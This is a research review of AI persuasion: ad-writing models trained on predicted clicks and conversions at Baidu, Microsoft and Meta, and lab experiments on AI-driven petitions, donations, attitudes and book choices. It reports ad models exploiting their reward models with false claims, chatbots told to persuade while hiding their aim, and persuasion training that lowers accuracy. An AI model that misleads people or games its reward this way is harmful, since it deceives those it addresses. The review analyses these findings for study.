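Clicks can come from curiosity, so a reward based on conversions should be closer to what advertisers want. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward, built at Baidu, the Chinese search company. A reward model estimates the chance that an impression leads to a click and then to a conversion, which is the product of the two chances in the shoe-shop auction. For each search and advertiser, an 8-billion-parameter language model writes five texts, and training favours those that score above the average of the five. The language model learns from predicted conversions because real ones are too rare and slow to grade each new text.

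In a live test, RELATE raised the combined click-and-conversion rate by 9.19% relative to an older production model. That comparison overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because Baidu had already developed a newer model that beat the old one by 5.25%. The newer model learned by imitation, partly from ads with many clicks. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 3.7% over the newer model. Wang and colleagues call RELATE's improvement statistically significant but report no margin of error.

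Another Baidu system allows a direct comparison of instruction and training. In *INTERACTOR*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write the longer descriptions below an ad's title. The model drafts a description, receives written criticism from other models, and revises the draft. Its reward combines a predicted click-through rate with checks that the text is informative and that the advertiser's website supports its claims. For comparison, the team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, detailed instructions and examples. Gemini's descriptions had a predicted click-through rate of 7.1%, against 12.4% for the trained model. Letting Gemini criticise and revise its own drafts did not help.

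The argument for platform data predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than the gap suggests because no real users compared the two models' descriptions. Both figures came from a click model trained in the same way as the one that supplied the rewards, so the two click models probably share errors that favour INTERACTOR. In a live test with over 60 million impressions, INTERACTOR raised advertising revenue by 0.74% (95% interval 0.13% to 1.40%) compared with Baidu's previous model, which had also learned from predicted clicks.

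### What the models learned to write

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, describe an early system that wrote ads for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They trained a click predictor on 207 million examples and used it to reward the language model that wrote the ads. They also penalised attractive phrases, such as "free shipping", that appeared neither on the advertiser's page nor in its own ads. In a nine-day live test, the finished system increased clicks by 1.31% and revenue by 1.68%.

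When the Microsoft team removed the penalty, 84% of the ads broke the rules on unsupported phrases, and almost every ad contained words like "official" and "free". The average predicted click score was 0.290 for a model trained only by imitation, 0.357 for the click-trained model without the penalty, and 0.312 with it. Penalizing claims that the advertiser had not made therefore removed about two-thirds of the predicted gain.

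RELATE shows a similar trade-off. A version rewarded only for suitable length and format had a predicted click-and-conversion rate of 0.128% partway through training. Adding the conversion reward raised this to 0.450%, but the ads became more repetitive, and their score for accuracy, relevance and compliance with advertising rules fell from 0.88 to 0.66. The complete system, which also rewards variety and accuracy, reached 0.203%, keeping about a quarter of the predicted gain.

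INTERACTOR's descriptions became more faithful with a much smaller loss in predicted clicks. One draft for an electric piano promised free shipping, which the seller's page did not mention, and the next draft left that out. Across the whole test set, the last revision raised the share of faithful descriptions from 80% to 87%, while the predicted click-through rate fell only from 12.5% to 12.4%.

A false promise of free shipping is a form of persuasion, since it gives the reader a false belief and may win a click. But it takes little insight into psychology, and the customer can discover the truth at the checkout, so this kind of skill would be of limited use for changing someone's politics. The results also suggest that a less scrupulous operator could get larger gains from the same data than those published. How much larger is unknown. Microsoft and Baidu had good reason not to show the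 public the ads written without safeguards, so the large gains for those ads are only predictions by reward models that the models writing the ads were learning to exploit.

### Testing more texts, or training again

A platform can also use its records without retraining the language model that writes the text. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. A ranking model, trained on an advertiser's past A/B tests, scores five texts from an ordinary language model. The language model receives the ranking and writes five more, and the system ranks all ten. After many such runs and a human review, the best candidates go into a live test that gradually shifts traffic towards the texts that are performing best.

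In the main experiment, Meta sent 5.1 million people one of 50 versions of a promotional email, 40 refined by AI and 10 written by people. The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. Two further campaigns produced gains of 46.7% and 36.2%. These gains are far larger than any from training a language model on clicks, but they compare the best of many AI texts with the best of a few human ones. In the main experiment, at most half of the AI versions beat the average human version. The version that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd of 50, and the model had placed the winner 19th. Most of the gain came from producing a few exceptional texts and having enough recipients to find them, much as the earlier calculations about searching would suggest. Lee and colleagues do not report conversions.

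The experiments also show why repeated training would need new click data. The researchers let the language model revise its texts up to three times with the ranker's help, then checked the results with a second ranker trained on different tests. By the second ranker's scores, the texts were 0.36 points better than the originals after one revision but only 0.16 points better after three. The scores from the ranker that guided the revisions fell much less. Further revision with the same ranker mostly fitted the texts to that ranker's quirks. A platform could correct the ranker with real clicks on the new texts, which it can collect continually.

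Baidu comes closest to doing so. It updates INTERACTOR's click model daily with new records, which since the launch in late May 2026 can include responses to the system's own ads. Wei and colleagues do not report how performance changes over successive rounds, so it is unknown whether the gains accumulate or level off.

Meta and Google have described less. In a November 2025 talk, *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning*, Nikulkov (2025) presented AdLlama's method as a technique for production systems but gave no new results. Meta's public accounts of rising conversions mainly concern models that choose ads. The largest of these, which Meta (2025) calls the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, does not write ads despite its name. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) is also about using people's past behaviour to rank ads. Meta's *2026* (2026), a review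 of its recent AI work, attributes a 3.5% rise in ad clicks on Facebook and a rise of more than 1% in conversions on Instagram to improvements in this kind of model. It also puts the annual revenue rate of Meta's video generation tools at $10 billion, but does not say that the tools learn from conversions.

Google also filters its generated ad text by predicted performance. According to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*, the company shows this text only if it expects it to do better than the advertiser's own, and refreshes it at least every 48 hours. Such a filter can raise conversions even if the model that writes the ads never learns from them. Either company may have trained models on purchases over many rounds without publishing the results, but there is no public evidence yet that such training produces large gains.

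## Do survey answers predict what people do?

If an AI that changes people's survey answers also changes their actions by a similar amount, a laboratory can train a model on answers and lose little persuasive power. The case for training on clicks and purchases is stronger if the two effects differ. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* by recording the same people's answers and actions.

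### Petitions and donations

The two experiments paid 14,779 British adults about £12 an hour to take part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model, such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or (in the second experiment) Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had told the model to persuade them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants were in a control group and talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

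Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it before and after the conversation. They could then sign the petition, but counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. The table shows the difference between the people the AI tried to persuade and the control group.

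| Outcome | First experiment (September 2025) | Second experiment (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points (£0.08) | not measured |
| Clicks in a tedious task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

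These are large effects for a short conversation. They seem to shrink when the action requires more of the participant, although the outcomes are on different scales. Signing a petition takes a minute and some privacy, and redirecting charity money takes nothing from the participant, but donating a bonus means giving up pay. The effect on the clicking task was not statistically significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. A purchase is more like donating a bonus than signing a petition, so the increase in signatures may overstate how much such a conversation would increase sales.

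### Attitudes and actions moved separately

The researchers also varied how the AI tried to persuade people. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the AI, combining five models with three kinds of persuasive instruction. The second compared eight strategies, including stirring up emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, and giving them facts about the issue. If survey answers predict behaviour, the versions that increase support the most should also produce the most signatures.

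A version's effect on support for the petition did not predict its effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The difference between changing attitudes and getting signatures was clearest for factual information. In the first experiment, models instructed to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given randomly chosen instructions, but they increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, facts were among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the other seven. The best strategy for signatures, which let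 the model choose from all the others, added 23.7 points. Versions that participants said had taught them more also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to political science's distinction between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets existing supporters to act.

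A single process could explain part of this pattern if people sign once their enthusiasm passes some threshold. A conversation could move an opponent from strong to mild disagreement, which changes the survey answer but leaves the person far from signing. A shift of the same size could take a supporter over the threshold. The researchers found that the difference was not due to supporters already being near the top of the attitude scale, but this does not rule out a threshold.

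Whether behaviour is a better measure than survey answers depends on what the persuader wants. Signatures are the better measure for a campaign that needs its supporters to turn out, but a poor one for a campaign that needs to convert opponents, because they miss most of the movement among people who are still unwilling to sign. A model trained on signatures would mostly learn what works on people who already agree. The same could be true of a model trained on purchases, if most buyers already wanted the product.

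### How strong a relationship could the experiments have missed?

The correlations come from 15 data points in the first experiment and eight in the second, because each version of the AI counts as one point however many people talked to it. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must reach about 0.51 with 15 points and about 0.71 with eight. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from about −0.60 to 0.79 in the second.

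Measurement error makes a real relationship even harder to see. Each version's measured effect is its true effect plus the luck of which people talked to it. If luck affects attitudes and signing independently, then on average

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects)

When the true effects are close together, chance accounts for a larger share of the variance in the measured effects, so the measurements are less reliable and the measured correlation moves towards zero.

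The true effects on signing were close together. In the second experiment, all eight measured effects lay within 7.5 points of each other. The researchers' test for differences between the strategies gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.4, where luck alone would produce about 7. So luck accounts for roughly 7/22.4, or 31%, of the variance in the measured effects. That leaves a reliability of about 0.69 and implies that the true effects had a standard deviation of a little over 2 points.

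The first experiment had only about 430 people per version, versus 1,000 per strategy in the second. Chance would typically shift each version's signing rate by up to 2.4 points (50/√430). If the true effects varied as much as in the second experiment, the reliability would be about 0.45. Attitude effects varied more and were probably more reliable, so the table uses an assumed reliability of 0.8 for them in both experiments. Its last column gives the chance that the average of the two results, weighted toward the larger set of versions, would be as low as it was.

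| True correlation | Expected in first experiment | Expected in second experiment | Chance of results this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 1% |

The experiments are good evidence against a nearly perfect relationship, but they could easily have missed a correlation of 0.5. Even if the true correlation were 0.7, there would be about an even chance that neither experiment produced a significant result. The 15 versions also share five models and three kinds of instruction, so they provide less information than 15 unrelated versions would. But the same people supplied both outcomes, so a group that happened to be unusually agreeable could score high on both, raising the measured correlation.

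The finding about facts is better supported, because it compares large groups directly and the researchers planned the analysis before the second experiment. The shortfall in signing, about 4 points, is roughly 2.4 times its standard error. Someone who chose a strategy by its effect on attitudes might well choose facts and get 7.5 points less signing than with the best strategy, or about 5 points less after allowing for luck. That is nearly a quarter of the best strategy's effect.

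The narrow spread also supports the argument from volume, because under the sample-size rule, detecting a 2-point difference in signing takes up to 10,000 people per strategy, ten times as many as the second experiment had. A platform could run many of these comparisons. But if eight different strategies produce such similar results, choosing among them has limited value. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to talk to the AI at all may matter more than what it says.

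### What studies of AI persuasion measure

Most studies comparing AI with human persuaders record only survey answers, so they cannot show whether people's actions match their answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. Of its 12 comparisons between AI and humans, ten measured attitudes, one measured an intention, and one measured a behaviour, which was whether people taking a quiz went along with the persuader.

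Two of the ten attitude comparisons used ratings of how effective a message seemed, which are even further from action than attitudes are. When a study offered several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour, so their meta-analysis did not favour attitudes. Their search ended in May 2025, so it missed the petition experiments.

The measured difference between AI and human persuaders was almost zero on average (0.02 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If attitudes and behaviour respond to different tactics, this is weak evidence about which is better at getting people to act. An AI that relies on facts could match a human at changing attitudes but collect fewer signatures, or a model trained on signatures could collect many more.

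### Personalised ads on Facebook and Instagram

A study on Meta's platforms compared survey answers with behaviour outside the laboratory. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, used language models to write ads for a travel article in the Guardian, a British newspaper. They ran separate tests in Britain on women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. In each test, Meta showed different parts of the audience one of five versions:

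- an image with no text
- a text meant for everyone
- a text in a tone meant to suit the group
- a text that added themes associated with the group, such as nostalgia for older people
- a text that stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest the group

None of the three kinds of personalisation significantly raised engagement (any interaction, such as a like, comment, share or save). Adapting the tone significantly lowered engagement among older people.

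The researchers then showed the four texts to 200 survey participants from each group and asked which they found most appealing and which they would be most likely to engage with. Women, men and young people most often chose the text meant for everyone. But on the platform, only 21% of the women who saw that text engaged with it, compared with 25% to 27% for the personalised texts. Among young people, 20% engaged with it, the lowest rate of the five versions. Older people predicted their own behaviour better. They preferred the text with added themes, which had the highest engagement in their group (20%), but they expected their peers to prefer the text with the adapted tone, which only 14% engaged with.

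The platform test was too small to show which text was best, so this result may not mean the survey failed. Each version had a budget of €20 a day for three days and reached about 640 people on average. With an engagement rate of around 22%, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 6.5 percentage points, a relative change of about 30%. Detecting a relative gain as small as AdLlama's 6.7% would take about 12,600 people per version. The researchers found no significant differences between versions among women, men or young people, so the survey had no clear winner to predict in those groups.

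Meta's system also selected who saw each version, and this divergent delivery affected the comparison. El Fraihi and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as estimates of how persuasive the texts were.

They measured this selection in another experiment, in which they set no limits on age, gender or interests and let Meta choose the audience. A few sentences of text changed who saw the ad, though not always as the writer intended. When the ad had an image and no text, 62.7% of the people it reached were men. Text in a tone meant for women cut this to 54.4%. Stressing the parts of the article relevant to young people raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%. But two of the three texts written for older people lowered their share from 14% to about 8%.

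This makes engagement harder to use as a score for text. In the main test, average engagement was about 23% among young people and 17% among older people. If a new text shifted 8% of an ad's audience from the older group to the younger one, overall engagement would rise by about half a percentage point, a relative increase of roughly 2%, even if the text persuaded nobody. That is much smaller than AdLlama's gain, but platforms can also use information other than age to predict who will engage, and selecting on that information could have a larger effect.

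In most groups, a personalised version of the text had the lowest cost per engagement on Meta, even though personalisation did not significantly raise the engagement rate. A model trained to reduce advertisers' costs could therefore learn to write texts that Meta's system delivers more cheaply, as well as texts that people are more likely to engage with.

### When people choose between two ads

Survey results can make AI's ads look much stronger. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 800 Americans each saw two ads for a fictional phone, one made by people and one with AI, and said which they preferred. They chose the AI ad 59.1% of the time. It did best when the ads appealed to authority (63.0%) or popularity (62.5%) and had almost no advantage when they stressed scarcity (51.5%).

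The experiment had many participants but tested only four pairs of ads, one for each appeal, and one of the researchers had picked the AI ad in each pair from the output of three models. It shows convincingly that people preferred those particular AI ads to those particular human ones, but four pairs are too few to conclude much about AI ads in general. Participants also had to choose one of the two ads, while most people on a platform ignore both. A preference of 59% to 41% could therefore occur even if the two ads led to equal sales or no sales at all.

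Alibaba's tests measured clicks, and in them a model given only instructions lost to human writers more often than it won. This does not strictly contradict the survey, because Alibaba used a much smaller model and tested product titles instead of complete ads. But anyone who had seen only the survey would probably have expected instructions to be enough.

### Vaccination reminders

The strongest evidence against relying on stated intentions comes from an experiment that did not involve AI and was large enough to detect small effects. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested text messages sent to patients of a Californian health system who were eligible for a COVID-19 booster. It measured uptake using vaccination records for 314,824 patients. Among those who got no message, 12.4% had the booster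 within four weeks. Reminders raised this by 1.13 percentage points on average.

Some messages added to a simple reminder by explaining how the new booster differed from earlier vaccines, correcting misconceptions or praising patients for their previous vaccinations. In an online experiment with 1,774 people, these additions raised the stated intention to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and participants rated the messages as more persuasive. But among 111,126 patients who received one of the messages, the additions had no detectable benefit over the simple reminder, with estimates ranging from −0.12 to +0.30 percentage points.

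Predictions were no more accurate. The researchers asked 40 people at behavioural science conferences to predict which of three messages would work best. Two of the messages suggested getting a flu shot at the same time, and 85% of the experts chose one of these, as did 93% of 498 members of the public, compared with the 67% expected from random guessing. In the field, those two messages did slightly worse than the simple reminder, though the difference was not significant.

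People's earlier behaviour predicted uptake better than their survey answers did. In a previous trial, inviting patients to "claim your dose" had increased first vaccinations. In the new trial, reminders with this phrase increased booster uptake by 0.78 percentage points more than other reminders with booking links. This supports the case for learning from real behaviour, as the platforms do, because the phrase had already changed behaviour once, and the messages that had changed only intentions failed to increase uptake.

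This comparison also has limits. The field trial could have missed a benefit of up to about 0.9 points from the extra information, which would be nearly as large as the effect of sending a reminder at all. Many patients had already received messages about COVID-19 vaccines, so they may have had little left to learn. An online participant who has to rate a message will also probably read it more carefully than a patient who glances at a phone, so the extra information might have worked if more patients had read it.

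### Why other comparisons are more favourable to surveys

A much broader review, O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, such as stressing the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting. The relative effectiveness of the alternatives was "strikingly similar" whether studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour, and O'Keefe recommends using them to test messages in advance.

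This finding is compatible with the petition experiments if intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether they supported a petition, and someone can support a petition without meaning to sign it. The vaccination trial is harder to reconcile with O'Keefe's conclusion because the researchers did ask about intentions. One explanation is that an average over hundreds of studies can be accurate while individual predictions are often wrong. Another is that two versions of a message often have nearly the same effect on both intentions and behaviour. The differences in intention and behaviour will then look similar because both are close to zero, even if one does not predict the other.

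Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, also found fairly strong agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between laboratory and field results across social science experiments that researchers had run in both settings. They warn that selective publication and the choice of studies to compare may have distorted the figure. The correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 in the petition experiments may also be lower because those experiments compared versions of one conversation that all worked about equally well. Experiments on different subjects probably vary widely in their effects, which makes a correlation easier to see.

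Survey answers have also matched real decisions on a sensitive subject. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret votes on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to check five kinds of survey experiment. In 2014 the researchers asked 1,979 citizens from the same towns to decide on invented applicants with similar descriptions.

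In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey design, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, estimated the effects of applicants' characteristics to within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. It was this accurate even though people might hide a preference about applicants' origins from a researcher, and more than ten years separated the survey from the votes.

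But this was a favourable case, because the survey task closely resembled the real decision. In both, people read a short description and answered yes or no, without having to spend their own money or remember to make an appointment. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* draws on psychological theory to explain that intentions should predict behaviour less well when people have little control over the action or run a high personal risk. The Swiss study also measured which characteristics mattered to voters, not whether a message could change their votes.

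On this evidence, the platforms have a narrower advantage than the argument claims. Survey answers can often distinguish an approach that works from one that does not, especially when the question closely matches the action. They are less reliable for choosing among several good messages, which training has to do once the obvious improvements have been made. A model trained on attitudes may then keep adding facts that change what people say without getting more of them to act. A model trained on behaviour would avoid that mistake, but it could instead become better at prompting people who already agree, with little effect on anyone else.

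## Can laboratory studies measure behaviour and train on it too?

Laboratories can observe actions as well as opinions. The petition experiments recorded signatures and donations alongside survey answers. Other recent studies have measured choices that cost participants money, and some have trained models on the results of persuasive messages and conversations.

### Raising money for charity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 paid participants. In the fourth, participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, while a control group had a conversation unrelated to the charity. All participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers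 came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6p. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the AI and the fundraisers is much more certain (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Most of this difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9p higher.

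The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked well in the petition experiments. They used the results of one behavioural experiment to design a better persuader for the next, which is a slow, manual version of a platform's feedback loop.

The other three experiments measured people's attitudes to British policies on a 100-point scale. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted their attitudes, compared with a neutral conversation.

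| Persuader | Change in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed people's attitudes, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point, but they still lost. The AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds and write only about 55 words per reply. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Its advantage over experts therefore seems to depend on people reading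 a lot of text, which few people do with an ad.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested something closer to an advertiser's aim by asking 2,012 Americans who read eBooks to choose a free book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The shopping software picked a fifth of the books on display at random and promoted them as "sponsored".

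| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that put sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, instructed to hide its intent | 40.7% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and the search engine's 22.4% was indistinguishable from that. Comparing 61.2% with 22.4% therefore means comparing persuasion with a kind of promotion that had no detectable effect. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade.

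Ordinary sales records reflect both persuasion and how well products suit their buyers. In this experiment, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they suited participants no better than the others, and the 41-point excess over chance must come from the promotion.

Participants did not care much about the books, however. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, but between 61% and 70% of each group swapped their chosen book for $1. The persuading chatbots did not significantly change this share, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the people the AI had steered were genuinely convinced. It could equally mean that the chatbots redirected weak preferences among books that most participants valued at less than a dollar.

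The seller of a sponsored book would benefit in either case. If participants kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 35% of the time, the share who chose a sponsored book and kept it would rise from about 8% with the search engine to 21% with the persuading chatbot. But there is no sign that the chatbot made people want a book more. Choosing a free book is also closer to a click than to a purchase.

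Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation asked participants for a firmer commitment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks that followed the conversations, one in which participants could commit to an action in principle and one in which they could commit money. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The model changed behaviour as well as beliefs, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. Developers therefore cannot count manipulative tactics in a transcript as a substitute for measuring the effects on people.

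### Training on recorded conversations

The largest public attempt to train AI on laboratory persuasion data is the levers study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people in Britain, who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

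Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations from the first of three experiments to train models in two ways. In the first, they selected conversations that had changed people's attitudes more than expected from the issue and the participant's background, and trained language models to imitate 9,270 of them.

The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Unlike AdLlama's training, this method did not change the language model that wrote the replies.

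The table shows the results for two of Meta's open models, in points of attitude change compared with a control group.

| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Imitation produced no significant gain across the two models, while the reward model added 2.3 points on average. The study's headline claim that such training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%" matches the smaller model's rise from 5.93 to 8.97 points. That rise made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

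Models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gained only 0.63 points on average, or about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too alike. This fits the earlier formula for choosing the best of many messages, in which the gain is proportional to how much the messages differ. Changing a model's instructions took fewer resources and gained more. Across the experiments, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

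Leading models may still have much to gain from training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two were thought to be about the same size, so the difference probably came from OpenAI's later training, whose details are not public. Choosing among a dozen similar replies is a weak form of training, and the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what a reward model can do.

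Some methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model reduced the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.9 points. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, which moved attitudes by 15.9 points, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

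False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. Models that make more claims apparently also make more mistakes, and rewarding a model for changing attitudes does nothing to discourage mistakes. In the comparison with expert humans, participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

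### How much data did this take?

AdLlama's reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of ads, more than 120 for every conversation in the levers study's training set. Each ad text had at least 2,000 impressions, so each pair had at least 4,000. By the earlier estimate, one survey answer provides about as much information as 12 impressions when the outcome is a click. The 56,283 conversations therefore provided roughly as much information as 675,000 impressions, or about 170 of Meta's pairs at the minimum number of impressions.

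Yet the smaller Llama model gained 51% and AdLlama 6.7%. These percentages are not directly comparable. The 51% is an increase in the attitude change that the conversation caused, while the 6.7% is an increase in all clicks, including those that an ad's image or product would have attracted anyway. AdLlama's figure also includes ads whose creators ignored its suggestions. The Llama model also had more room to improve, because it had received only general training in conversation, while the model AdLlama was compared with had learned from curated ads.

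Even with those allowances, the levers study shows that a useful persuasion score does not require millions of examples. Its 56,283 conversations would cost about $190,000 to collect at the $3.33 per session used earlier. Barnes's proposed 30 million chats would be more than 500 times as many.

A smaller experiment found that imitation made a model more persuasive, but training on comparisons added little. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests to persuade, and then on persuasive arguments. The third stage used pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, with a variant of direct preference optimisation, the method that the Alibaba team applied to product titles. They tested texts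 from each stage on American participants. The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the first, but the third added only 0.03.

This is weak evidence against learning from comparisons. The experiment divided 835 people among five groups of about 167, so by the sample-size rule, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.31 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a worthwhile gain from the third stage. Texts by GPT-4 also had no more effect than neutral ones, whereas a single message from GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points in the levers study, so the texts or the measurements may have been unusually weak.

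### Training on actions

None of these studies trained a model on donations, signatures or purchases. The levers study trained its reward model on attitudes, and this reward model made the Llama models include more factual claims. In the petition experiments, facts changed attitudes without producing more signatures, so the reward model may also fail to change what people do.

A laboratory could avoid this by training on actions, and it would not face the platforms' shortage of purchases. For example, every participant who finished the charity experiment had to decide how much to give. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 41p for individual donations and, after adjustment for people's earlier answers, about 15.5 points for attitudes in the levers study. With these figures, the sample-size rule gives the number of participants needed to detect a 10% difference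 between two persuaders.

| Outcome | Calculation | Needed for each persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, where a typical leading model has an effect of 10.6 points | 16 × 15.5² / 1.06² | 3,400 people |
| Donation, where the AI has an effect of 21.3p | 16 × 41² / 2.13² | 5,900 people |
| Purchase, at 1 in 1,000 impressions | 16 × 0.001 / 0.0001² | 1.6 million impressions |

A donation therefore provides more than half as much information as an attitude. Matching the information in the levers study's 56,283 conversations would take donations from roughly 98,000 people and cost about half a million dollars, including the £1 bonuses.

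The weakness of such data is that the stakes are small. Participants gave away money that the researchers had just given them, and £1 is much less than the price of a pair of shoes. A £50 bonus would be more realistic but would add almost £5 million to the study's cost. Platforms observe people spending much larger sums of their own money, at no extra cost.

Researchers can also use behaviour that is already public. Dalmiere and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected 1.57 million pairs of similar promotional tweets. Both tweets in a pair were by the same author, but one had received far more likes. A small model trained on these pairs outperformed GPT-4 at making texts more persuasive. A like takes even less effort than a click, but people who did not own the platform could obtain these records.

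### Topics, opponents and transcripts

Laboratories can study how to persuade people who initially disagree, which advertisers rarely pay for. The levers study assigned political positions at random, so many participants talked about a policy they opposed. In the comparison with expert humans, 48% of initial opponents supported the policy after talking with the AI, while 24% to 34% did after talking with people, depending on the group. Advertising platforms direct messages towards people who are likely to respond, so they collect less evidence about changing other people's minds.

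Laboratories also record what someone believed before and after the conversation, along with every reply. A platform might record that a customer read an ad and bought something, but not which argument mattered or whether any did. Most of its records also come from ordinary advertising, without a control group.

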